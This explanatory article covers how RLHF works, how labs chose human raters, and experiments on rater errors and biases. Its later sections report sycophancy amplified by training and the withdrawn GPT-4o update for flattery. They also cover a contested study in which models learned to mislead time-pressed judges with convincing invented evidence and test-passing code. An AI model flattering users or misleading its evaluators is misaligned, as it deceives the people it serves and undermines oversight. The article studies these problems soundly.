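loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

A larger margin for "significantly better" pushes the two scores further apart. On held-out safety comparisons, Meta's safety reward model scored the rater's choice higher 94.3% of the time when the rater had called it significantly better, but 55.3% of the time when the difference was negligible. Raters also agreed with one another less on close pairs, so the low figure does not necessarily mean the reward model was flawed.

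### Training the chatbot on the reward

RLHF trains the chatbot towards higher scores, but chasing the score alone is risky, because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that raters compared. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is the answer. The chatbot in training gives that answer with probability π(y | x), and the starting model, already trained on demonstrations, would give it with probability π₀(y | x). β sets the size of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, so making an answer 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model reduced its reward by 0.05 × 4.61 (the natural log of 100), or about 0.23 points.

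The penalty also affects how much of the raters' disagreement remains in the chatbot's answers. In theory, the chatbot with the highest average adjusted reward gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give the tenant A or B, and A scores 1.10 points more. With β at 1, the trained chatbot would give A 75% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. It would give A 90% of the time with β at 0.5, and 99.6% of the time with β at 0.2. At 0.05, B would almost disappear, although a quarter of raters preferred it. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves the chatbot in the same direction.

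OpenAI made these adjustments with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, which changes the model in small, cautious steps. InstructGPT at first became worse at some standard language tests as raters came to like it more. The researchers reversed most of the loss by mixing in ordinary text from the model's original training:

objective = average adjusted reward + γ × average log π(ordinary text)

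The number γ sets how much the ordinary text counts. Increasing β instead worked less well.

Meta at first used a simpler method called rejection sampling. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest, as if a rater had written that answer. One version, trained only on answers from the version before it, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

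Reward models have to be trained on new comparisons as the chatbot changes. Christiano and colleagues showed why with the video game Pong. When they collected feedback only at the start, training sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Meta collected new comparisons every week, using its latest models, and Anthropic updated its models about weekly for five weeks. A laboratory that works this way keeps needing raters, though not necessarily the same ones.

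### Direct preference optimization

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model in 2023. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the ideal chatbot described above, in which an answer's probability depends on its reward. The same relationship also works backwards, so the reward can be calculated from the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for the prompt

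The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives:

loss = −log σ(β × {log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]})

Training adjusts the chatbot directly, making the chosen answer to a given prompt more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. The laboratory needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training.

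DPO treats disagreement among raters the same way. If 75% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the part of the formula in curly brackets has to reach 11 for the formula to predict that 75%. At that value, a chatbot that began by giving A and B equally often would give A about 59,000 times as often as B. DPO also learns only from the answers in its dataset, whereas a reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

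### How the raters were chosen

The papers that established these methods differ widely in how they selected raters:

| Work | Raters and selection | Volume | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors with one or two sentences of instructions | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per video game | No rate reported |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Freelancers and agency workers who passed paid training | 64,832 comparisons | 77% with researchers, on a subset |
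| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 contractors, screened on four criteria | About 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings | 72.6% with one another |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Mostly Mechanical Turk workers, about 20 of whom supplied some 80% of the data | About 162,000 comparisons | About 63% with researchers |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Workers who passed four tests | 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons | Higher on clearly different answers |

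The contractors' task in the 2017 work needed little skill. They watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, showing simulated robots or Atari games, and picked the better one in three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgments would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. On many of the games, the contractors' judgments were about as useful as 40% fewer error-free judgments from a computer. The researchers suggested that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and irregular working hours could explain the difference.

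Text was harder to judge. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI left quality control of the ratings to Scale AI and checked the results afterwards. When choosing the best of four texts, raters agreed with the researchers 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. Random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. Raters also favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the model learned to copy.

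OpenAI supervised its next group much more closely. Stiennon and colleagues hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They first paid recruits to judge a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately told recruits which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour regardless of output, answered their questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

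Before seeing the original post, raters wrote what they understood each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then gave their preference on a nine-point scale. The researchers drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to compare raters with one another.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for people who could handle sensitive subjects. It tested how often candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves. It also asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Candidates generally needed about 75% agreement and a score of 6 out of 7 for their written answers, but the final choice was subjective. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast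 Asia.

OpenAI told these raters to put helpfulness to the user first while it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they assessed the finished models. A rater following these instructions could therefore have preferred one of two answers during training and the other in the final assessment.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose raters for their writing and deliberately did not select them for agreement. They invited US workers with Mechanical Turk's Masters status, which later studies gave requesters no reason to pay extra for, and looked closely at the most productive ones. They kept those whose conversations with the chatbot were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They preferred this method partly because writing was easier to check. The team also hired people on Upwork, where paying by the hour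 made it easier to encourage high-quality work, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster.

The theory about good writers had only modest support. These workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The resulting reward model still chose the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people in other research averaged 75%.

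Meta's selection process was the strictest in the group. The first test took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, candidates gave judgments on 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, and they had to match the team on at least 27. Finally, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, which Meta scored for quality.

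If the questions on Meta's third test had been as contentious as OpenAI's, someone with a 73% chance of agreeing with the team on each question would have had only about a 5% chance of passing. Meta therefore either chose clearer questions or turned away most careful people. A test with clear questions does little to measure how well someone judges close cases.

### Whether selecting raters helped

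An agreement rate of 73% could reflect mistakes or differences in taste. If every comparison has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, two people who are each right about 84% of the time will agree 73% of the time. Two careful people would also agree 73% of the time if there were no right answer and the public split 84% to 16% on every pair. Better screening could raise agreement in the first case, but in the second it could do so only by removing people with minority tastes.

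OpenAI's results suggest that some of the disagreement was unavoidable. On the same summaries, raters agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. This higher figure does not prove that their first judgments were wrong, because discussion can produce a shared opinion as well as correct an oversight.

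Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with lower agreement did not improve their reward model for summaries. In a separate test, leaving out judgments that raters were less sure of made the model less accurate. These raters had already passed the training, so the results don't show what would happen if a laboratory accepted anyone who applied. They do suggest that, once raters meet a reasonable standard, a laboratory may gain more from extra judgments than from stricter filtering. Taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually bought one judgment per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

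For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same companies, who did not take the screening test and only assessed the models. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did, and liked InstructGPT about as much. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose judgments they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. So the chatbot had not simply learned the quirks of 40 people. However, OpenAI had screened mainly for sensitivity to harmful content, and agreement on ordinary prompts would not show whether that screening worked.

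Meta reported that different platforms and vendors led to "markedly different downstream model performance", without naming them or giving the size of the difference. This is the most direct statement in these papers that better human work produces a better chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the better vendors paid more, tested more strictly or wrote clearer instructions. None of the five works tested whether higher pay for proven raters improved the model. Controlled experiments with altered or mistaken labels provide better evidence of how much rater quality matters.

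### Rubrics as rewards

Laboratories can train a chatbot without comparisons when a computer can check its answers, as in mathematics or programming. The model earns 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The tenant's question has no such check, and neither does most medical or legal advice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extend the method to these subjects by scoring each answer against weighted criteria written for that prompt. In its simplest form, the reward is:

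r(x, y) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k

Each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and each w is that criterion's weight. Checking only whether the answer is correct is the special case with one criterion and a weight of 1. Under the earlier rubric for nail holes, answer B scores 8 and answer A scores −4.

A gap of 12 in Bradley–Terry scores would predict that all but about six raters in a million prefer B, while a gap of 12 rubric points reflects only the weights somebody chose. A laboratory using rubrics therefore has to decide how to scale the points before it adds a penalty for drift.

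Rubrics let an expert's reasons go directly into training. A comparison shows only that a lawyer preferred one answer to another, and if that answer was longer, the reward model might learn to favour long answers. With a rubric, the lawyer can require an answer to mention local law and can give no credit for length. Rubrics can also help where a computer can check the final result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that combining rubrics with checkable answers has done better than using either alone.

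Rubrics can require a lot of expert work. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to build the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and wrote the grading criteria. HealthBench uses these criteria to measure models rather than train them, but laboratories could use similar criteria as a reward in training. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance remained about a third lower than their average, so a single average can mislead.

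Research on expert rubrics has since moved from single answers to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses guidance from subject specialists to provide dense rewards, which give feedback on many parts of the work instead of one mark at the end. Raters doing this kind of work need professional knowledge more than the speed that earlier comparisons demanded.

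### AI judges trained to match people

The AI models that check answers against rubrics can also judge ordinary comparisons between answers. Human judgments then serve as examples for the AI judge and as a standard for checking it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes AI judges that received nearly the same guidelines as human raters. Their version left out the passages on using language models and, for judges that could not browse, the passages on searching the web. The judges also saw up to eight comparisons that people had already labelled, as examples to follow when judging a new pair, with notes on each one, such as how objective or controversial the question was.

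AI judges can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. *TaP* (2025) tested this on 300 pairs of answers. Human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while the highest agreement between a person and an AI judge was 90.33%. The AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. *TaP* treats these results as evidence that AI judges reliably reflect human preferences.

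An AI judge can look more reliable than a human rater simply because it never picks the less popular answer, which could explain the high figure. Suppose that in every pair of answers, 88% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random will agree 79% of the time, while an AI judge that always picks the popular answer will agree with a random person 88% of the time. High agreement between AI judges is also weak evidence that they are right, since Kohli's nine judges made so many of the same mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

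### What the published accounts leave out

Meta's next major report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes six rounds of training, each with new human comparisons. Raters chose between answers from two different models and could then edit the one they preferred to improve it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the original preferred answer second and the rejected one last. Editing adds a written demonstration to the comparison, so it helps if raters can write as well as judge.

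Even the more detailed papers leave large gaps. Meta's description of annotation for *Llama 2* gives the pass marks for its tests but not how many people took them, how many passed or what they earned. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic spoke to workers to make sure their pay was fair, and raised it when slower models held them up. Most companies disclose less than this, but the paper still doesn't measure whether pay affected the quality of the work.

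All of this describes models that are at least two years old by December 2026. It can't establish how many people rate today's chatbots, what qualifies them or how often they agree. Companies could publish this information in system cards, the reports on safety and performance that accompany new models, without identifying raters or revealing private conversations. A useful disclosure would report pay and how often raters agree, separately for those who supply training data and those who only test the finished model. Leaked guidelines are more recent, but they show only part of what raters are told to reward.

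### What a rater's judgment is for

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on why the laboratory consulted raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, or provide evidence about something the designers don't know. They can also have authority, meaning their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree.

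Evidence can concern either a fact, such as a safe dose of medicine, or the public's opinion, such as which words people find offensive. Each purpose calls for different raters and a different response when 75% choose A:

| Purpose | Whom to select | What to do with a 75–25 split |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Treat departures from the designers' view as errors |
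| Provide evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually accept the majority answer |
| Provide evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Keep the 75%, because the split is the finding |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Apply a fair decision rule, such as majority vote, possibly with protection for minorities |

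Agreement with the designers is a good test only for the first purpose. Agreement among raters can also help with facts, if their mistakes are independent. Coyne advises against both tests for public opinion and authority, because people who represent a divided public should disagree.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT under the extension model, since OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers and acknowledged that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. By the same reasoning, Meta's tests for *Llama 2* belong under extension. Anthropic's 2022 work fits the evidence model better because Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. The authority model is rarer, but one example is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer decide which groups' judgments count and in what proportions.

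Most projects mix these purposes, which sometimes conflict. OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups they could judge for, which suggests it wanted their independent knowledge, but it also selected people who shared its researchers' judgments. A rater told only to judge whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, personal opinion or community standards. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why agreement among raters is low. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving similar raters different instructions for the same answers.

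Coyne also warns that companies can use raters to shift responsibility. A company might say that it deferred to experts or the public when it had in fact selected people who agreed with it and overruled the rest. Raters would have authority only if they were actually representative, not just called representatives, and if the company accepted some decisions it disliked. To the objection that people whom a company hires and pays can't have authority over it, Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies with power over the government itself, and that a company could make a similar commitment.

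Coyne recommends collecting judgments separately for each quality a chatbot should have. For the tenant's question, a laboratory could ask housing lawyers whether A states the law correctly, and ask its own designers how formal the reply should sound. It could ask a representative group whether chatbots should give legal advice at all. Collecting judgments separately would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the results when they conflict.

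Even if the reward model preserves a 75–25 split, the chatbot may not, because training with a weak drift penalty can nearly eliminate the less popular answer. A laboratory that wants its chatbot to reflect divided opinion also has to set up the final stage of training to preserve that division.

Platforms' usual ways of rewarding proven raters suit some of these roles much better than others. A lawyer's licence is relevant to judging whether an answer states the law correctly, and a high approval rate can identify someone who applies a company's guidelines well. But if raters are supposed to represent the public, promoting those whose work reviewers accept most often could remove the people whose disagreement the laboratory needs.

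## Experiments on how raters' errors and preferences change a model

Raters can choose the wrong answer by accident, perhaps by misreading the question or pressing the wrong button, or because of a preference many raters share, such as a liking for confident writing. Accidental errors mostly weaken what a model learns, and a laboratory can make up for them by collecting more comparisons. Collecting more does not stop the model from learning a shared preference.

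### The arithmetic of random and shared errors

Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a fault on the platform flips 20% of their choices at random. A's share of the recorded votes is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%. A still scores higher than B under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the gap between their scores falls from about 1.10 to 0.62.

| Labels flipped at random | Recorded share preferring A | Learned score gap |
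|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, a laboratory needs about three times as many comparisons to be equally sure that raters prefer answer A. The effect on the chatbot can still be small. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is 0.2 and that model gives both answers equally often, the ideal trained chatbot gives A 95.7% of the time, instead of 99.6% without the flipped labels.

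A bias that raters share can reverse the result. Suppose 75% of raters would prefer the cautious answer about nail holes if both answers sounded equally sure, but every rater gives confident wording an extra 1.5 points. The cautious answer goes from 1.10 points ahead to 0.40 points behind, and only 40% of raters choose it. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would give a more precise estimate of that 40% but wouldn't correct the bias. With the same drift penalty, the chatbot would give the confident answer 88% of the time. Deliberately wrong ratings act like random errors when they are scattered and like a shared bias when raters coordinate them.

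### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the results, with either 86 million or 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The average score gap halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and when 33% were flipped for the larger one. In the example above, it would halve at 23%.

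Accuracy, meaning how often a model scored the raters' choice higher on new pairs, hardly changed at first. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points, although its choice reversed on 11% of the pairs. The loss was small because almost as many choices went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A laboratory that looks only at accuracy could therefore miss a lot of noise.

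Errors on close pairs did the most damage. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps erased nearly everything both models had learned, while flipping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Gold questions are poor at catching errors on close pairs because a gold question needs a clear answer.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, and the model trained on those labels picked no better than chance. The scores it gave its picks still rose as the number of candidates grew. Any scoring method would produce that pattern, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight. The result shows why a rising reward is poor evidence that a chatbot is improving. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks,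 so the test doesn't show what people would have thought of them.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested random labels instead of flipped ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter of them were random and 75.7% when half were. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so a dataset with 50% random labels contains about as many errors as one with 25% flipped labels. Both experiments suggest that reward models can still rank most pairs correctly after training on data with a moderate amount of random error.

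Errors do more harm when models train on questions with checkable answers, according to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe level. When every reference answer was wrong, accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, was 11.4% lower than with clean data. With half the answers wrong, several algorithms meant to cope with noise all did worse than ordinary training on clean data.

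One reason may be that the same wrong reference answer is used every time the model attempts the question, whereas a mistaken comparison is only one of many. This matters for experts who write hard prompts with reference answers. A rate of doubtful answers like the 29% FutureHouse reported for part of Humanity's Last Exam would be high enough to harm training.

It's hard to measure how noisy real comparisons are because preferences have no answer key. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset are noisy, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. If 39% of labels were flipped at random, a true split of 75 to 25 would appear as roughly 56 to 44. But some of this apparent noise is probably real disagreement between people.

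### Instructions, tools and sources of ratings

A good way to test whether expertise is worth paying for would be to have lawyers and raters without legal training make the same comparisons, train a chatbot on each group's ratings, and ask other lawyers to judge the results. The closest published experiments vary the help that raters receive or where the ratings come from.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same raters labeled three sets of comparisons under different conditions. The researchers then used each set to improve a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

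| What the raters had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Notes on the type of question and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The notes, detailed rules and outside tools | 74.2 |

The rules required raters to use a search engine for questions that needed fact-checking, and to have an AI model run any code they were judging. The three sets contained different comparisons, but reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by at most 0.6 points, so the choice of comparisons probably doesn't explain the 3.2-point gain. Some of the gain may come from the AI assistants that raters could consult. Even so, these raters had the same knowledge throughout and produced much more useful labels once they could check the answers. A lab that gives raters three minutes and no search engine may be wasting much of what it pays for their expertise.

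Careful selection also mattered more than quantity. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. People checked only a small part of the data, and AI judges checked the rest.

Training on poor human feedback can make a chatbot worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three chatbots with 7 to 8 billion parameters on several sets of human preferences. One set, SHP, infers preferences from the scores of comments on Reddit. An AI judge rated all three chatbots less helpful after training on SHP than before. They improved steadily with HelpSteer3, in which raters followed written guidelines to compare chatbot answers. Removing unsuitable topics and filtering the Reddit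 comments by score did not bring SHP's results up to HelpSteer3's.

Reddit users reward jokes and early comments as well as useful ones, and their comments don't read like a chatbot's replies. The experiment can't separate these causes, so it is only indirect evidence about rater skill. It does show that a laboratory can't judge what it is buying from the description "human feedback" alone.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

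A reward model can predict which answer raters prefer without using their reasons for preferring it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They split expert raters' written explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points, then measured how many of those points each of 19 AI models also made.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred answer B, mainly because answer A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's small o3-mini model also chose B, but praised its emojis and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. It did not check either answer's length and matched none of the expert's four points. The larger o3 model also chose B and matched three of the points.

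Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the raters' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the raters' reasons. The best models gave only about 40% of the raters' reasons.

Wang and colleagues then trained two judges, with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters, using the product of two scores:

reward = verdict score × reasons score

The verdict score is 1 if the judge chooses the same answer as the raters and 0 otherwise. The reasons score rises when the judge gives more of the raters' reasons and lists them early. A judge that reaches the right verdict but gives none of the raters' reasons gets no reward. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the judges wrote good explanations and then reached verdicts that contradicted them.

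| Measure | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average, 14-billion judge | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Benchmark average, 30-billion judge | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Trained chatbot's score on hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Trained chatbot's score on creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

The last two rows are the most important because they measure a chatbot trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge. Its improvement on hard prompts is within the margin of error, but its improvement on creative writing is clear. Creative prompts often contain requirements such as a word limit, which a judge can ignore if it earns full marks whenever its verdict is right.

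Training on verdicts alone also made the judge's explanations worse. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When training also gave credit for the raters' reasons, the share fell almost to zero.

A rater's written explanation can be valuable training data, and collecting it costs little extra if the rater already writes one. But people don't always know why they chose an answer. Wu asked 50 Prolific workers to compare chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers pointed out the switch only 9% of the time, and some defended the rejected answer in detail.

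The choices may still have been sound, because workers made them before the switch. Wu also counted a switch as noticed only if the worker explicitly mentioned it, and 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the switches. But the experiment casts doubt on treating explanations as proof of careful judgment. A reason that someone can check, such as "answer A is over 100 characters", is more useful than one that simply sounds sensible.

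### Confident wording

Raters miss more mistakes in confident writing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several language models to respond with either authority or caution, then had Prolific workers look for errors in the responses. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger in confident responses than in cautious ones.

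The workers had 100% approval ratings, and in a related experiment workers with the same ratings passed more than 97% of the attention checks. They were reading, but verifying facts takes more effort than noticing tone. A platform would have had trouble catching this bias with its usual checks, and it couldn't have raised the required approval rate, which was already at its maximum.

Overall scores had a similar weakness. When workers rated responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, a refusal to answer lowered the score much more than a factual error did. Confidence and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because better responses also tend to sound more confident. The difference in detected errors doesn't depend on that correlation, because the researchers set the tones they compared. One limitation is that the researchers' own checks served as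 the expert standard, and they knew what they were looking for.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained on many human preferences, sounded more confident than other models whose answers earned similar scores. They called this preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

Later work suggests that careful data selection can reduce a reward model's bias toward style. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, includes hard cases in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters picked the better answer in only 42% of these cases, which is worse than chance. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the newer and more carefully checked data, got 86.5% right. Noisy feedback may also worsen a related bias toward longer answers. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's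 length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were wrong.

### Agreement with the user

Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing human preference data. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

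Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong habit. Suppose a starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.5 points higher than correcting ones, which corresponds to 62% of raters favouring agreement. With a drift penalty of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5 / 0.2), or about 12, so a chatbot trained to the optimum would agree 84% of the time. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the trained chatbot would agree 11% of the time, a much smaller increase in percentage points.

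The result depends on how strong raters' preferences are, as well as on how many pairs agreement wins. Suppose 60% of raters favour the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% favour it in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The nine mild preferences add up to about 3.6 points for agreement and the tenth counts 4.6 points against it, so the correcting answers score higher on average. A few very clear judgments from raters who recognise a serious error can outweigh many mild preferences for a pleasant reply.

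Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions, adding a user's wrong belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored agreement higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to select answers, giving it more answers to choose from led to more agreement on these prompts and more correction on the rest. A model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than a similar one trained only on demonstrations.

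These results support and refine Sharma and colleagues' explanation, and also show that reward models usually favoured the correction. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points when an answer agrees with a false belief, just enough to prevent training from increasing sycophancy. A laboratory would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version of the penalty in training.

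They also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, as the tenant would with a thumbs-up. If this conjecture is right, a laboratory could reduce sycophancy by having different people write the prompts and rate the answers, which would cost less than finding raters with no biases.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI initially said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation that May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

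The feedback OpenAI blamed therefore came from ordinary users, who were often rating replies to their own questions. This fits the conjecture about people who write prompts and then rate the answers, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and memory, and thought the combination might have caused the problem.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. The company released it anyway because its automatic tests looked good and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. In this case, a few paid testers gave a better warning than feedback from many users did, although OpenAI gives no figures in its account for how often such warnings are right.

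### Persuading raters who are short of time

RLHF could also teach a chatbot to make its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in two models with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs.

The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the arguments in three minutes each, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs in ten minutes each. Judges earned more for correct decisions. For the passages, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

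| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings made for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the passages, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that judges wrote. Judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' work as on the earlier models', so they had not simply become careless.

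In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious bugs in the experiment. In one version of the passage task, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can earn a higher reward only by arguing more convincingly for a guess.

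Chandna and colleagues then repeated only one of the three versions, the one that used general chatbot preferences. When they used a newer model and made a few changes to make the set-up more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared, but the model still learned little. When they also fixed the bugs, RLHF appeared to make the model much more accurate.

The original figures for the passages are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is limited for a different reason, which is that its reward came from two easy automatic tests instead of human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose these tests to imitate how their judges checked programs, and they matched the judges' checks fairly well, but a laboratory could avoid much of the problem by running more tests. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.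 It is still uncertain how often models learn to mislead when the training works properly. There is much stronger evidence that raters miss errors in confident writing.

### Human and AI feedback at the same price

AI feedback has become far cheaper than human feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a comparison cost 67 cents from a person and 6 cents from an AI model. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the cost in 2026 at $1 or more for a person, sometimes above $10, and less than one cent for a leading AI model. A laboratory could therefore buy at least 100 AI judgments for the price of one human judgment, but if its raters secretly use AI, it pays the human price for AI feedback.

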